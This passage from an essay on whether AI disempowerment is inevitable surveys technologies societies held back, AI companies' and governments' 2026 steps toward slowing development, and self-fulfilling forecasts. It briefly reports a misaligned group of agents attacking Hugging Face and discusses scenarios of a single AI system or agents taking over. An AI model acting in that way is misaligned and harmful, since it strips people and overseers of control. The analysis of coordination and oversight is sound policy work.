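Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, but biologists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise it and natural predators could not digest it, so it might spread without limit.

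Kate Adamala and John Glass, who build synthetic cells, started working towards a mirror cell around 2018. The following year the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants totalling nearly $4 million for mirror-cell research (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In December 2024 a large group of scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. Several of them had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass say they rarely support bans but think this research should stop unless compelling evidence shows the danger to be acceptable.

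According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the technical report warned that if nobody raised serious concerns, well-intentioned research would probably end in the creation of mirror life. Since then, the research seems to have stopped. A team writing for Think Global Health knows of no scientist who still has mirror life as a long-term goal. But *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), published by the research institute RAND, says that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell. Both accounts could be true if those laboratories have since dropped the goal, but no inspector can check whether they have.

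Governments have begun to act too. In July 2026 the US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms, as part of a wider ban on making biological agents more dangerous. But according to a footnote, stopping all such research by American organisations would need further legislation. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that officials will now explore rules for privately funded work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* recommends a global forum to agree on red lines, but there is no treaty on the subject.

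Kalra and colleagues also advise the United States to commit to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects others are. This is the opposite of what the argument from conflict between states implies. It makes sense because a mirror bacterium could kill its makers as easily as their enemies, so nobody would gain by making it first. But a state might still make one if it rejected the science or believed it could control the organism as a weapon. Some experts doubt the danger. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington argues that mirror bacteria would compete badly with ordinary ones and not survive well.

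The scientists gave up an ambition rather than a working technology, since most experts think mirror life is one to three decades away. Mirror life would mainly be useful for making mirror molecules for longer-lasting drugs, and chemists can already make some of these molecules without a mirror organism. Still, the scientists best placed to create mirror life turned against it voluntarily, before companies and armies had a stake in it.

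### Two collections of cases

AI Impacts searches for what it calls resisted technological temptations. To qualify under AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, somebody must have been able to expect substantial value from a technology but not pursued it because of harms that would mostly fall on others. This excludes inventions that people dropped because they cost too much or would have hurt the people making them. The group has investigated three cases in detail, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough values for each:

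- Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight could be worth $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held back even the experiments.
- Nuclear power could save $1–10 billion and thousands of lives a year in countries that have restricted it.
- Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, could have saved at least $1 trillion and 100,000 lives during the covid pandemic.

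Nuclear power shows how restraint can reinforce itself. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted that nuclear plants would supply 55.8 per cent of American electricity by 2000, but they have supplied about 20 per cent since the late 1980s. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, says that safety rules made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. Because companies built so few plants, they did not learn to build them more cheaply, and nuclear power remained uncompetitive. Regulators had little reason to loosen the rules, since the public blames them for accidents but not for missed benefits.

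Restraint can also be fragile. For decades climate scientists treated research on cooling the planet as taboo. Then in 2006 Paul Crutzen, one of the most respected among them, published a paper on it, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

Korzekwa himself points out the main weakness of these cases, that it is unclear who was tempted to use the technology. If a country cooled the planet, most of the benefit would go to other countries. Pfizer would have earned little more by selling its covid vaccine two months earlier, because demand was going to last. AI companies, by contrast, expect to collect much of the value they create.

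Maas uses broader criteria, and his longlist has about 160 candidates. He includes technologies that were delayed or abandoned for any reason, so some of his cases involve no restraint. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for some five thousand years, apparently because nobody had thought of it. He attributes the decline of the early electric car partly to buyers who considered petrol cars more masculine, but petrol cars could also travel further. Other cases are more convincing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned weapons designed to spread radioactive dust, and treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War.

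The longest ban he mentions is the Tokugawa shoguns' 250-year ban on firearms in Japan. Historians dispute how strict it was, and Japan was then at peace and largely closed to foreigners. After American warships forced the country to open in the 1850s, it rearmed quickly. This fits Dafoe's theory rather well, because restraint lasted only while competition was weak.

Maas finds that governments often gave up a technology because it looked too expensive or unworkable, or because of infighting among officials. In a few cases they seem to have been moved by risk, treaty commitments or public pressure. He argues that his list probably understates how often people hold back, because weapons that were never built are easily forgotten. That is plausible, but the list's criteria are so loose that it also overstates how often people resisted a real temptation. Maas says that many of the cases need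 further investigation.

### What determinists can reply

Determinists can explain much of this record by pointing out that societies gave up little by holding back, because in nearly every case people had another way of getting much of what the technology offered.

| Technology | Advantage on offer | Substitute | Who held back, and for how long | Who did not | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
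| Nuclear weapons | Deterring or defeating a rival | An ally's nuclear protection | Most states that considered them, some for over 50 years | About ten states | Alliances, pressure and inspections |
| Biological weapons | Cheap mass killing | Nuclear weapons | The United States since 1969, most states since the 1970s | The Soviet Union, secretly, for about 20 years | Low military value and a strong taboo |
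| Human cloning and heritable gene editing | Healthier children or chosen traits | Embryo testing | Nearly all scientists, for about 30 years with cloning and 10 with editing | One known researcher, in 2018 | Laws, professional disgrace and slow benefits |
| Mirror life | Knowledge and a supply of mirror drugs | Mirror molecules made by chemists | Scientists in the field, since 2024 | Nobody known | An early warning and danger to the maker |
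| Nuclear power | Cleaner electricity | Coal, gas and renewables | Some countries, for about 40 years or more | France, China and others | Regulation and public opposition |
| Cooling the planet | Less warming at low cost | Cutting emissions, though slowly | All large states, since the 1970s | No state | Opposition from scientists and activists |
| Vaccine challenge trials | Faster vaccines | Ordinary trials | Most drug companies, since the 1970s | Researchers who ran at least 60 trials | Ethics boards |

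This reply is largely right, but some of the substitutes existed only because people created them. West Germany could do without its own nuclear weapons because the United States chose to protect it. If governments can create substitutes in this way, they might hold back a technology even when no substitute exists yet.

Determinists can also say that all these cases are merely delays. Heninger accepts that most of his evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years. He thinks this helps in judging whether a pause could last a century, but much less in judging whether one could last a thousand years. In one of his examples, China's Ming dynasty stopped sending out its treasure fleets in the early 1400s, which he estimates delayed colonialism by about 50 years, and then Europeans colonised much of the world instead. If humans can lose control of their future only once, a pause that ends in that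 loss has only postponed it. But a delay is still valuable if people use the time well, for instance by learning how to keep powerful AI under control.

The hardest objection to answer is that limits on AI may be difficult to verify. Inspections helped restraint last where the temptation was strong, as with nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union cheated for two decades on a treaty that had no inspectors. Korzekwa notes that anyone can see when a company starts building a nuclear power plant, whereas a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. In 2026 the think tank IFP was still recommending that the United States and China prepare ways to verify limits on AI. Once somebody has trained a model, others can also copy it like any other software, and Heninger thinks it is much easier to stop people inventing something than to stop them copying it.

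AI lacks other features that made restraint easier. In his essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas writes that governments found it easier to drop projects that needed many years of work, had uncertain rewards and produced nothing profitable along the way. AI companies can sell each model while they build the next. Restraint does not always require verification, however. Nixon gave up biological weapons without it, and some biologists stopped working on mirror cells without it. They saw little to gain from continuing, even if others continued.

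### Always, usually and for how long

Not every society adopts a technology that would give it a large advantage. Most governments that considered nuclear weapons decided against them, and some had dangerous neighbours. Even so, somebody may always build such a technology. Of the cases here, only nuclear weapons clearly offered a quick and overwhelming advantage, and the United States built them within a few years of learning that it could. One case cannot establish a general rule, but this one gives no reason to expect restraint.

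Which version matters depends on how humans might lose control. In Dung's argument, one builder is enough. If a single AI system could take over the world, a ban that stopped all but one of the possible builders would fail, whereas having only ten nuclear powers looks like a success beside the 20 that Kennedy feared. Korzekwa similarly observes that two nuclear plants are about twice as risky as one, but one AI system might endanger everyone. Gradual disempowerment, however, requires most of the world to adopt AI widely, and countries have often refused a technology that their neighbours used.

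This evidence doesn't show whether societies usually adopt advantageous technologies, because AI Impacts and Maas looked for cases of restraint, while Milner and Solstad studied 20 technologies that had spread. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to list technologies that people seriously proposed, without regard to whether they were adopted, and estimate how much each would have benefited the people who could have built it.

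Societies have often held back technologies for decades, and many of those pauses continue. That is far too short a time to show that humanity could forgo superintelligence forever. But the laboratory employee who told Teslo that nobody can stop it "at this point" was talking about a technology that his industry expects within years. Many pauses have lasted much longer than that, although the temptation to develop the technology was usually weaker.

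## Is coordination on AI as impossible as the arguments assume?

Every argument for inevitability assumes that competitors will not stop together. In January 2026 the head of Anthropic thought a slowdown was hopeless. By December he was asking for one, OpenAI had proposed limits on superintelligence, and both companies had delayed some of their own work.

### From hopeless to necessary

Anthropic explains its existence partly by the premise that coordination won't prevent powerful AI. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 describes its work as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front than to leave the field to those who care less. The claim is conditional, but the bet makes little sense unless powerful AI probably is coming regardless, because a company that could prevent it by staying out would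 have little justification for building it.

Amodei was blunter that month in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he judged that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable. If one company held back, others would build it almost as quickly, and if all the companies in democracies held back, authoritarian countries would keep going. According to Quartz, he saw a "trap" in the trillions of dollars at stake.

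In March, protesters had already asked AI companies to commit to stopping if every other AI company in the world agreed to stop too. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had informally accepted something like this in principle, while Anthropic had expressed interest without committing itself. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, called the request reasonable but very unlikely to succeed. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), published the same month, names the ability to restrain development as one of three things that safe AI depends on. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself.

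By June, Amodei wanted governments to have more power over AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. He proposed mandatory testing and legal power to block dangerous models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), this went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

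In September he went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a misaligned group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. He still thought that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones.

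Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he was not asking anyone to stop training models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, he wrote that he still considered stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". If a pause were only infeasible, Anthropic might be stuck in a race that it would like to leave, but if a pause is also undesirable, Anthropic is racing partly because it wants to.

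Amodei gives reasons of both sorts. He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz takes "infeasible" to refer to a pause that China does not join, and asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. The answer matters for the no-coordination premise because, if Amodei would refuse even that pause, something besides distrust between rivals is keeping the race going, and a treaty that removed the distrust might not end it.

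### What the companies did

Amodei's September plan had three steps. First, each company would admit outside evaluators. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. They would need government support for this because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

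Anthropic took the first step alone, promising evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Altman promised the same for OpenAI, and xAI's Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither man fully endorsed the plan. The evaluators could still make an agreement easier to verify, because they would work among the staff.

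METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Evaluators can evidently publish findings that a company would not welcome. The estimate also means that Anthropic was speeding up while its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down.

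On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. He called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved to safety and security work and more than 100 would follow, though smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

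A sceptical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, and it released new models on 9 November, shortly before its shares began trading. The blogger nevertheless believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

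The prospectus also warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic relative to its competitors and cost it revenue. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, a company would not accept such a cost at all, let alone without a promise from its rivals. Anthropic's pledge in June had applied only if every rival did the same. However, the cost may have been small. Anthropic's shares rose by nearly 16 per cent on the day of the announcement, but this is poor evidence of what investors thought about the delay, because index funds had to buy the shares that day.

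According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI had already paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, at a "real competitive cost". OpenAI says it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. Better information could partly solve that problem, but it would not help if each company simply wanted to exploit the others' restraint.

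A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, because people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system. The limits could rise as safeguards improve. To pass the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that they can still monitor what their models are doing. Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

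OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds with perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, its perplexity is

exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N]

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words each time. A perfect predictor would score 1. A limit on capability would therefore be a minimum perplexity, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going below it.

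Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in a post on measuring model capabilities. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought such a limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

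This is a real disagreement, but both sides want some limits. Amodei also wants thresholds that a model may not pass without better safety and security, though he would have a qualified agency set them. Neither company has yet accepted a numerical limit at which it would have to stop.

### What governments did

On 29 September President Trump and the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an independent auditor and report to an independent committee of its board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord has no penalties and does not say who will choose the auditors.

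Trump called the agreement "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The four measures concern how carefully companies build AI, so a company could follow all of them and still build it faster. The regular meetings may prove more useful, because rivals would need a forum like this to agree on a pace.

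Trump had already rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep the country out of global governance. It had some reason to be suspicious, since Amodei wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China while seeking its cooperation on safety. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a reply to Amodei, argues that his talk of an arms race with autocracies makes a world war fought with AI more likely.

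The United States and China have at least started to talk. Amodei credits the White House with steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their long-range missiles, so a race can continue for years after a hotline is set up.

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, Al Jazeera reported, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks.

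Members of the US Congress have proposed binding rules. The strictest bill, from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The news site Transformer describes three other proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. None of them was law in early December.

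| Step in 2026 | Who took or proposed it | Kind | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting outside evaluators | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Unilateral | No law requires it |
| Training pause in September | OpenAI | Unilateral | Temporary |
| Six-week delay and 14-day wait | Anthropic | Unilateral | Anthropic decides when to resume |
| White House Accord | Six companies and the US president | Voluntary and joint | No penalties |
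| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Voluntary and joint | The United States and China did not sign |
| Limits on superintelligence | Altman and Brockman | Proposal for a joint standard | No agreed numbers |
| Global framework | Guterres | Proposal to governments | No agreed text |
| Bills to block or ban dangerous AI | Members of Congress | Binding if passed | Would not bind China |

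Amodei doesn't think voluntary steps are enough, because one company that ignored them could endanger everyone. Some of the people building AI seem to agree. Ruxandra Teslo, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, says that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them but feel that they cannot stop on their own. This fits the premise that competitors cannot restrain themselves, but it also suggests that some of them would welcome a law that restrained everyone. To show that coordination is impossible, the premise has to rule out such a law as well.

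### A few days and a few trillion dollars

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. The group's model implies that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The company loses much less than six weeks of progress because its other research continues during the delay.

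Waiting before using new models for research would achieve more, because the wait would apply to each new model. If Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid progress, the group predicts that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide ranges, and they depend on a model of something that has never happened.

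Lifland and his colleagues think making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so they think an international agreement is probably needed. By their standard, everything companies did in 2026 falls years short. Amodei appears to believe that good choices within democracies could make the risk very small, and if he is right, a much more modest slowdown might be enough. People who disagree about how hard it is to align AI will therefore disagree about whether this record is encouraging.

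Financial commitments also make restraint harder. The Next Web reported in October that, by Bloomberg's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, mostly on building and running data centres. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November. Investors who have paid for growth will resist limits on it, and executives who agree to limits may have to answer to those investors.

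But a slowdown would not waste all this spending. A data centre can run existing models for paying customers while its owner waits to train a new one, and many businesses have hardly begun to use the models they can already buy. The investment therefore creates more pressure against a permanent ban on better models than against a delay of a year or two.

### Stopping without an agreement

A company can stop developing AI without waiting for its rivals, but people who agree about the danger disagree sharply about whether it should. Scott Alexander rejects the view that it should, which he named SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". As he describes it, worried companies should stop, worried employees should resign and worried countries should ban AI progress, whatever anyone else does.

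Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A, but he thinks it probably won't happen. Without one, much of the hope lies in his Plan C, in which the most careful companies stay ahead, use their lead to make powerful AI safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Nobody is left to do this if the careful companies have already stopped. He puts the chance that an excellent version of Plan C would work above 90 per cent. He started from his overall estimate of a 25 per cent chance of disaster and supposed that excellent execution would cut it by a little more than half, so the figure is only as reliable as that estimate.

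Mowshowitz replies that people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone, and that "someone else would do it anyway" is not one. He concedes that Plan C would suffer if every careful company stopped, but argues that a few resignations and moderate pauses might help both plans by alerting the public and governments. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is some evidence for this. According to Alberto, it brought safety concerns into the mainstream, which helped Amodei's essay find a receptive audience.

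Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sides with Alexander. He argues that safety work takes money and time that only a company with a lead can spare, and that if the leaders paused, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent. He also believes that AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years. If he is right, governments have at least that long to negotiate, and Plan C is less urgent than Alexander thinks.

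In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that Plan C amounts in practice to openly racing for dominance. In both cases, a group decides that it is the responsible one and accelerates to beat the others. This is a serious problem for Plan C as a general rule, because every leading company can think itself more careful than its rivals. If they all act on that belief, they produce the race that each says it is trying to survive.

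The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander has attacked the weakest form of unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a leading company stop training frontier models, move its staff to alignment and product work, and resume if its pause does not lead others to pause. The company would give up part of its lead but could still return to Plan C.

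Irving also disputes that companies are more willing to promise to pause if others do than to pause alone. To keep a conditional promise, a company has to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals' actions oblige it to stop, and companies seldom act on such evidence. A company that pauses alone can define the pause to suit its own teams. If he is right, an agreement among all the companies could start with one company's pause.

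Lifland and his colleagues recommend something similar for the United States. It would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

Either plan would test the no-coordination premise much better than anything that happened in 2026. The premise would look stronger if a leader paused openly for several months and its rivals used the time to overtake it. If the rivals paused too, the premise would be false of them, at least for a while. Anthropic's six-week delay is the closest to such a trial so far, but it is short, research continues during it, and rivals have to rely on Anthropic's statement of when it began.

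## How could a prediction of disempowerment bring itself about?

If one AI company openly paused, its rivals would decide whether to follow based partly on what they expected one another to do. Predictions can change those expectations. An executive who has heard for years that nobody can stop the race may see little point in pausing too. Critics who call predictions of disempowerment self-fulfilling have effects like this in mind, but the sociologist who coined the term defined it fairly strictly.

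### Merton's bank

Robert Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) starts from a remark by an older sociologist, W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Merton illustrated it with the Last National Bank, which is flourishing in 1932 until a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors. A bank lends out much of the money it takes in, so it cannot repay everyone at once. Anxious customers queue to withdraw their money, the growing queue draws more people, and the bank soon fails. The bank is fictional, as *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) points out, but Merton thought the story helped to explain the failure of hundreds of real banks in the 1930s.

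People who join a bank run need not be foolish. A customer who knows the bank is sound should still withdraw her savings if she expects enough other people to believe a rumour that it is failing. Likewise, the head of an AI laboratory may think an agreement to slow down is possible, but race anyway because he expects his rivals to have given up on one.

Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to behave in ways that make it true. If the bank had already been insolvent, the rumour would not have been self-fulfilling, because depositors would have lost money even if nobody had believed it. Merton feared a "reign of error", in which the prophet cites the collapse as proof of having been right all along.

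Merton's main concern was racism. White trade unionists kept black workers out of their unions on the grounds that black workers broke strikes. Exclusion left many black workers with few jobs except those that employers offered during strikes, and when they took those jobs, they seemed to confirm the unionists' belief. Merton had some evidence that the exclusion caused the strikebreaking, because it virtually disappeared in industries where unions began to admit black workers. Nobody can make the same comparison for AI as a whole, because we can't observe a world in which people never heard the predictions of disempowerment.

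### Was the prediction false to begin with?

Someone who calls disempowerment inevitable claims that humans will lose control of their future and that nothing they could do would prevent it. If both claims are true, the prediction cannot be self-fulfilling, because humans would lose control whatever they believed. Critics who call the prediction self-fulfilling are therefore assuming that disempowerment is not inevitable. They may well be right, but they need separate evidence that people have a choice, such as the record of societies that held back useful technologies.

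Suppose people could resist losing control to AI but don't, because they think resistance is hopeless. Their belief would still have been false, whereas the rumor that Merton's bank was insolvent came true. But the claim that nothing can be done may become correct later, if people believe it throughout the years when they could still stop superintelligence.

If humans were disempowered, historians would struggle to tell whether the belief that it would happen had made the difference. Economists have had this trouble with currency crises, in which investors who expect a currency to fall sell it and so push it down. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) recounts that many researchers have argued that such crises can be self-fulfilling, but the economist Paul Krugman thought the crises of the 1990s supported this less strongly than some of them had claimed. Economists had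 many crises to compare and good records of prices and reserves, whereas a historian of disempowerment would have only one case.

A conditional forecast can be true from the start and still do harm. Suppose somebody says that AI will disempower humanity unless the laboratories coordinate. This may be correct, yet some listeners may stop trying to persuade the laboratories because they conclude that coordination will never happen. Merton's definition does not cover this case, because the listeners' false belief, if they have one, is about what the laboratories will do rather than about AI.

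Merton's condition fits beliefs about rivals better than it fits claims about humanity's fate. In one of his examples, two nations believe war between them is inevitable. Each arms itself in response to the other's preparations, and the expectation eventually helps cause the war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see a similar danger today. Many people in the United States assume that a race with China is under way, and in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. But Rendall et al. judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing". If they are right, Americans who act on the false belief that China is racing could provoke it to race.

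But outsiders can't easily tell what the Chinese government intends, and some Chinese companies are openly ambitious. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) mention in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Although one company's plan is not a national race, it makes the American belief less plainly false than the rumour about Merton's bank.

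### How a public forecast can prove accurate

The bank is either sound or insolvent, but people usually forecast disempowerment as a probability. A forecast of 60 per cent might raise the true chance from 40 per cent to 60 per cent, or only to 45. Dealing with such cases requires knowing how the chance of an event depends on what people have heard about it.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern took up this problem before Merton did. In 1928 he argued that economic forecasting was impossible because a forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. Two papers answered him in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied prices, while Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate or the underdog. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon all concluded that an accurate public forecast is possible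 in principle, even though people react to it.

Let q be the forecast, and let f(q) be the probability of the event once people believe that forecast. The forecast is accurate if

q = f(q)

The result requires f to be continuous, which means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the probability jump. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a proof that can be drawn as a graph. The forecast runs from 0 to 1 along the bottom, the resulting probability runs from 0 to 1 up the side, and the two are equal along the diagonal. At a forecast of 0, the curve f must be on or above the diagonal, because no probability is below 0. At a forecast of 1, it must be on or below the diagonal, because no probability is above 1. Since the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and wherever it does, the forecast is accurate.

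The curve may touch the diagonal more than once, however. Suppose that people work hard to keep control of AI as long as they think they will probably succeed, and gradually give up as they grow more pessimistic:

- If the forecast is 40 per cent or lower, the chance of disempowerment is 20 per cent.
- Between forecasts of 40 and 70 per cent, the chance rises in a straight line from 20 to 90 per cent.
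- If the forecast is 70 per cent or higher, the chance is 90 per cent.

Forecasts of 20, 55 and 90 per cent are then all accurate. The 55 per cent forecast lies halfway along the sloping part, where f(0.55) = 0.2 + (0.7 ÷ 0.3) × 0.15 = 0.55. Accuracy does not absolve a forecaster, because one who announces 90 per cent can be honest, careful and correct, and still have made disempowerment four and a half times as likely as it would have been after a forecast of 20 per cent.

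The middle forecast is unstable. If people believe 50 per cent instead of 55, the true chance falls to about 43 per cent. A forecaster who notices this and announces 43 per cent lowers it to about 28, and the next revision lowers it to 20. If people start at 60 per cent, the same process raises the chance to 67, then 82, then 90. So two societies with the same technology and nearly the same opinions could end up with very different futures.

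Comparing forecasts with outcomes does not show whether a forecast influenced the outcome. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, observes that a forecaster who shapes events can look like one who merely predicts them well. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of achieving accuracy, learning and steering. A video service can learn what its users like, or it can steer them by displaying a video so prominently that they watch it as predicted. An AI company that forecasts superintelligence and then builds it is clearly steering.

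The example depends on people reacting strongly. Along the sloping part, every extra three points of pessimism add seven points of risk. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) includes a model with a weaker reaction, in which the true probability moves only part of the way towards the forecast. Suppose the chance of disempowerment would be 20 per cent without a forecast, and that it moves halfway towards any forecast made. A forecast of 90 per cent then raises it to 55 per cent. That forecast is wrong, but it nearly triples the risk. The only accurate forecast would have been 20 per cent. So critics who worry that a prediction could do serious damage do not need to prove that it would fulfil itself.

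People may also react in the opposite direction. Suppose that

f(q) = 0.9 − 0.8q

For example, the chance of disempowerment might be 90 per cent if nobody sees any danger, but fall to 18 per cent if people believe a forecast of 90 per cent and take precautions. In a footnote, Merton called this kind of forecast a "suicidal prophecy", because people who believe it make it fail. If the chance falls in a straight line as the forecast rises, the only accurate forecast is 50 per cent, because believing it makes the chance 50 per cent. A forecaster who cared more about safety than accuracy would announce 100 per cent, which would reduce the chance to 10 per cent, at least until people noticed that he exaggerated and stopped believing him.

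*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that critics of the 1954 result doubt that societies react as smoothly as it requires. For example, a parliament might pass a strict law only if the forecast exceeds 50 per cent, and the law might cut the risk from 70 to 20 per cent. Every forecast up to 50 per cent would then lead to a risk of 70 per cent, and every higher one to a risk of 20 per cent, so no forecast would be accurate. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that in his model of markets under uncertainty, a correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

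Perdomo deals with sudden jumps by letting the forecaster choose between forecasts at random. In the example of the parliament, the forecaster could announce 50 per cent three times out of five and 51 per cent the rest of the time. The forecasts would average 50.4 per cent, and the event would happen in 50 per cent of cases. This can work for a hospital that predicts heart disease in thousands of patients. But humanity can permanently lose control only once, so being right on average means little, and nobody could check whether a forecast of 55 per cent had been accurate.

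### When a rival's expectations matter

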